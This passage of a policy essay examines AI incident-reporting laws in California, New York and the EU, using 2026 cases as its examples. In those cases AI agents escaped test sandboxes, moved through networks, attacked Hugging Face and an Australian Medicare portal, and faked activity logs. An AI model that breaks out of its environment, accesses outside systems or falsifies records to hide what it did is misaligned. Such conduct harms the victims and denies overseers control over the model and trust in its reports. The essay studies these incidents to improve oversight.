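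The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has published a guide to such reports, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. The guide explains that New York and the EU also require these reports. It identifies several weaknesses in current practice, including that policies designed for public releases may miss dangers in the weeks or months before a release, and that outsiders see little of how companies use their best models in that time. Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. At that pace, a model could enter internal use and reach the public between two quarterly summaries.

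IAPS proposes that whenever a lab begins using a substantially more capable or riskier model, it write a new report arguing that this use is safe. The report would cover the danger from insiders as well as from the model, and only regulators would receive the most sensitive details. One format would satisfy all three sets of rules.

Arnold and Llerena also point out that if a company has to report only the risk assessments it carries out, and no rule sets a minimum standard for them, it has a reason to do fewer or weaker ones. California's reporting duty has this weakness because it covers "any assessment" the company has made. A lab would break SB 53's rules on frameworks if it ignored internal risks altogether, but might not if it assessed them briefly.

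### When the clock would have started for OpenAI

OpenAI staff had four chances to recognise the behaviour that led to the Hugging Face attack. For each one, the table shows when a report would have been due if the behaviour had counted as a reportable incident that day. It treats New York's law as if it had already been in force and uses the EU's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches.

| What OpenAI staff learned in 2026 | California | New York | EU |
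|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May: agents were using a message board and reaching the internet | 10 June | 29 May | 31 May |
| 27 June: agents were moving through the internal network | 12 July | 30 June | 2 July |
| 5 July: agents had taken over a shared service | 20 July | 8 July | 10 July |
| 20 July: the activity was probably linked to the Hugging Face attack | 4 August | 23 July | 25 July |

A report about the late-May observation would have come at least a month before the attack of 11 to 13 July under any of the three regimes. A report prompted by the June alert or the July outage would also have come before the attack under New York's and Europe's deadlines, but not under California's.

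A legal deadline for reporting might have helped mainly by bringing the message board to the attention of OpenAI's leaders. To send even a four-line report on 8 July, someone would have had to ask a lawyer whether the event qualified, and the lawyer would have asked what the agents were doing and who else had seen it. The regulator that received the report would probably not have prevented anything three days later.

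But the late-May observation was probably not reportable under any of the three. Nobody had died or been injured, so in California and New York only the category for deception could apply. According to OpenAI's technical report, the activity took place during training, so the exception for tests would not have excused the company. The category also requires deception and a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Agents that leave one another notes are breaking a rule but not necessarily deceiving anyone, and in May few people would have thought the notes raised the risk that much. New York's "reasonable belief" standard would not have changed this, because it reduces the evidence a company needs without widening the definition of an incident.

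In Europe, unauthorised internet access would have been reportable only if it amounted to a serious cybersecurity breach. On the same day, agents used other people's exposed credentials on Hugging Face, which is closer to such a breach, but OpenAI has not said that the team saw this. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a company uses only for research before putting them on the market.

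The July attack is a harder case. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told state legislators on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes this partly to the law's exception for safety tests. Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading of that exception fits the wording better. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, not to find out whether a model would attack a real company.

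They still doubted that the attack met the other conditions, partly because nobody outside OpenAI knew in July whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. That became known on 26 August, when METR and Redwood Research reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. On the same day, OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and wrote that current models make loss-of-control incidents possible. Both statements came after Snow had given his opinion, and together they make a reasonable case that the attack was reportable. If so, OpenAI's 15 days began on 26 August at the latest. The state's office has kept to a narrow view of the law, telling Mission Local that it "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

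The EU Code applies more clearly, because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches even if nobody is hurt. The research-only model that did most of the damage may fall outside the AI Act, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part. OpenAI became aware of its models' probable involvement on 20 July, so it had until 25 July to report. The European Commission could not have fined OpenAI for missing that date, because the Commission's enforcement powers began in August. OpenAI told Bloomberg it had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities, but did not name them.

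Regulated companies and regulators now both think California's AI law, SB 53, is too narrow. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which once opposed the law, now wants it to be tougher. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to put SB 53 into practice, concludes that the state must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before Congress, would also be too narrow. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, it would require reports only of events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", so a company could argue that July's events were exempt.

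Arnold and Llerena would base the duty to report an event on how much can be learned from it. A lab would report behaviour that was unexpected, revealed advanced ability in a dangerous field, or exposed a failure of its safeguards. The late-May observation would have qualified as both unexpected behaviour and a failure of safeguards.

### What the companies have disclosed

Because these rules are so narrow, the companies themselves "decide when to report worrisome AI behavior", as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* puts it. Until the summer of 2026, they reported very little. On 20 July, OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted material on a public website. The next day, the company admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack.

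Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's September assessment, the models had been told the exercise was a simulation, but someone had mistakenly left the test connected to the internet. The company judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted signs that the systems were real, but it found no attempt at concealment in these cases. Meta disclosed a similar case in August.

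OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October, most dating from May or June, according to *Fortune*. In one case from June, an agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September. The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to *Information Age*.

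The Medicare delay lasted at least two months. If OpenAI knew in June, it took far longer to notify a government than any of the three regimes allows for a reportable incident, and the remedy is a duty to report. If it found out only when it searched old records, its monitoring had missed a break-in at a public agency and better detection is needed.

Under the three regimes, the incident would have been reported to Sacramento, New York or Brussels, if it qualified at all, but not to Australia. SB 53 allows Californian officials to pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not list foreign governments or victims. Data-breach laws usually make the organisation that held the data responsible for notification, which does not help if that organisation is unaware of the break-in. A lab that discovers its agent has entered someone else's system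 is often the only party able to warn the victim, so requiring it to do so promptly would fill the most obvious gap.

Several causes could explain so many disclosures in three months. Models may have become good enough at hacking that spring for such events to become common. The attack on Hugging Face may also have prompted the labs to search their records. OpenAI reported on 28 July that its review was finding other cases in which models had used exposed credentials, which supports this explanation. Companies may also have already known of some cases and published them once a rival had disclosed its own, or once a journalist was about to report them. OpenAI's late confirmation that its agents had taken over the German wiki fits this third explanation.

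All three causes probably contributed. Outsiders could distinguish them if each disclosure gave three dates: when the event happened, when anyone at the company first noticed it, and when the company told those affected. A long gap between the first two dates would indicate poor monitoring, and one between the last two, reluctance to disclose.

The sequence also shows that a lack of disclosure is weak evidence that no incident occurred. In July, KQED listed Meta among the developers that had not revealed any such event, and warned that this did not mean they had none. Meta disclosed one within weeks.

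### Objections to wider reporting

Wei and Heim warn that if the threshold for reporting is too low, ordinary product complaints could overwhelm a system meant for safety. But NASA has handled an average of about 40,000 aviation reports a year, and its analysts still find hazards in them that are missing from other sources. California's threshold is too high, since none of the summer's break-ins by AI models met it. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring full reports for only the worst events and brief notices for a wide range of others, and a notice with four entries is not much of a burden.

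Duplication is a more reasonable complaint. In cybersecurity, 22 American federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements between them, some covering the same events. AI companies will soon have to follow different deadlines in California, New York and Europe. SB 53 already lets California accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal rule, and states could accept one another's reports in the same way.

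The legal risk of reporting is harder to dismiss. After OpenAI published its account of the attack, California's attorney general opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena around the start of October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. His November lawsuit also blames OpenAI for the attack, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). Lawyers at other labs may well conclude that OpenAI published too much. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Companies that fear lawsuits may also keep fewer records, which would damage the audit trail.

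Yet OpenAI could not have kept this attack secret, because Hugging Face had already announced it. Evidence also suggests that compulsory reporting makes companies more careful. One study that Wei and Heim cite found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report them even when thieves also took the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

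Aviation rules protect pilots who report near misses, but not pilots who crash. A law on AI could likewise bar regulators from using a prompt report of a near miss to punish the company or the employee who sent it, while leaving the company fully liable for harm to others. SB 53 exempts reports from public records law, which keeps them from journalists, but nothing in its reporting section stops the attorney general from acting on them.

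Publishing details of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers exploit it, and Wei and Heim agree that sharing security vulnerabilities carries risks that sharing other safety lessons does not. The usual solution is to tell the people who can repair the flaw before telling the public. OpenAI told the supplier of its compromised software about one flaw on 6 July and published a detailed technical report seven weeks later. Withholding everything would also do harm, because other companies may use the same software. Arnold and Llerena also found that outside experts had done much to explain the attack using facts that were already public.

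The last objection is that counting incidents penalizes the companies that look hardest for them. OpenAI has published 19 cases and Anthropic four, but this does not show that OpenAI is almost five times as dangerous, because the two lists cover different kinds of event and the companies may run different numbers of agents and monitor them differently. If one lab has 20 incidents in a year and detects 90% of them, while another has 40 and detects 10%, and both report honestly, the safer lab will report 18 incidents and the more dangerous one only 4.

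In the 1990s, the researcher Amy Edmondson saw this effect in a study of eight hospital nursing units. She had expected the best-run teams to make the fewest drug errors, but their recorded error rates were higher, apparently because their nurses felt safe enough to admit mistakes.

Labs could make their incident counts more informative by also publishing how many agent sessions they ran, what share they monitored, and who noticed each incident first. A company gains little on that last measure by not looking for incidents, because victims and journalists will then find more of them first. The Hugging Face attack would count against OpenAI because the victim detected it first. OpenAI would get credit for a break-in that it found in its own records and promptly reported to the system's owner.
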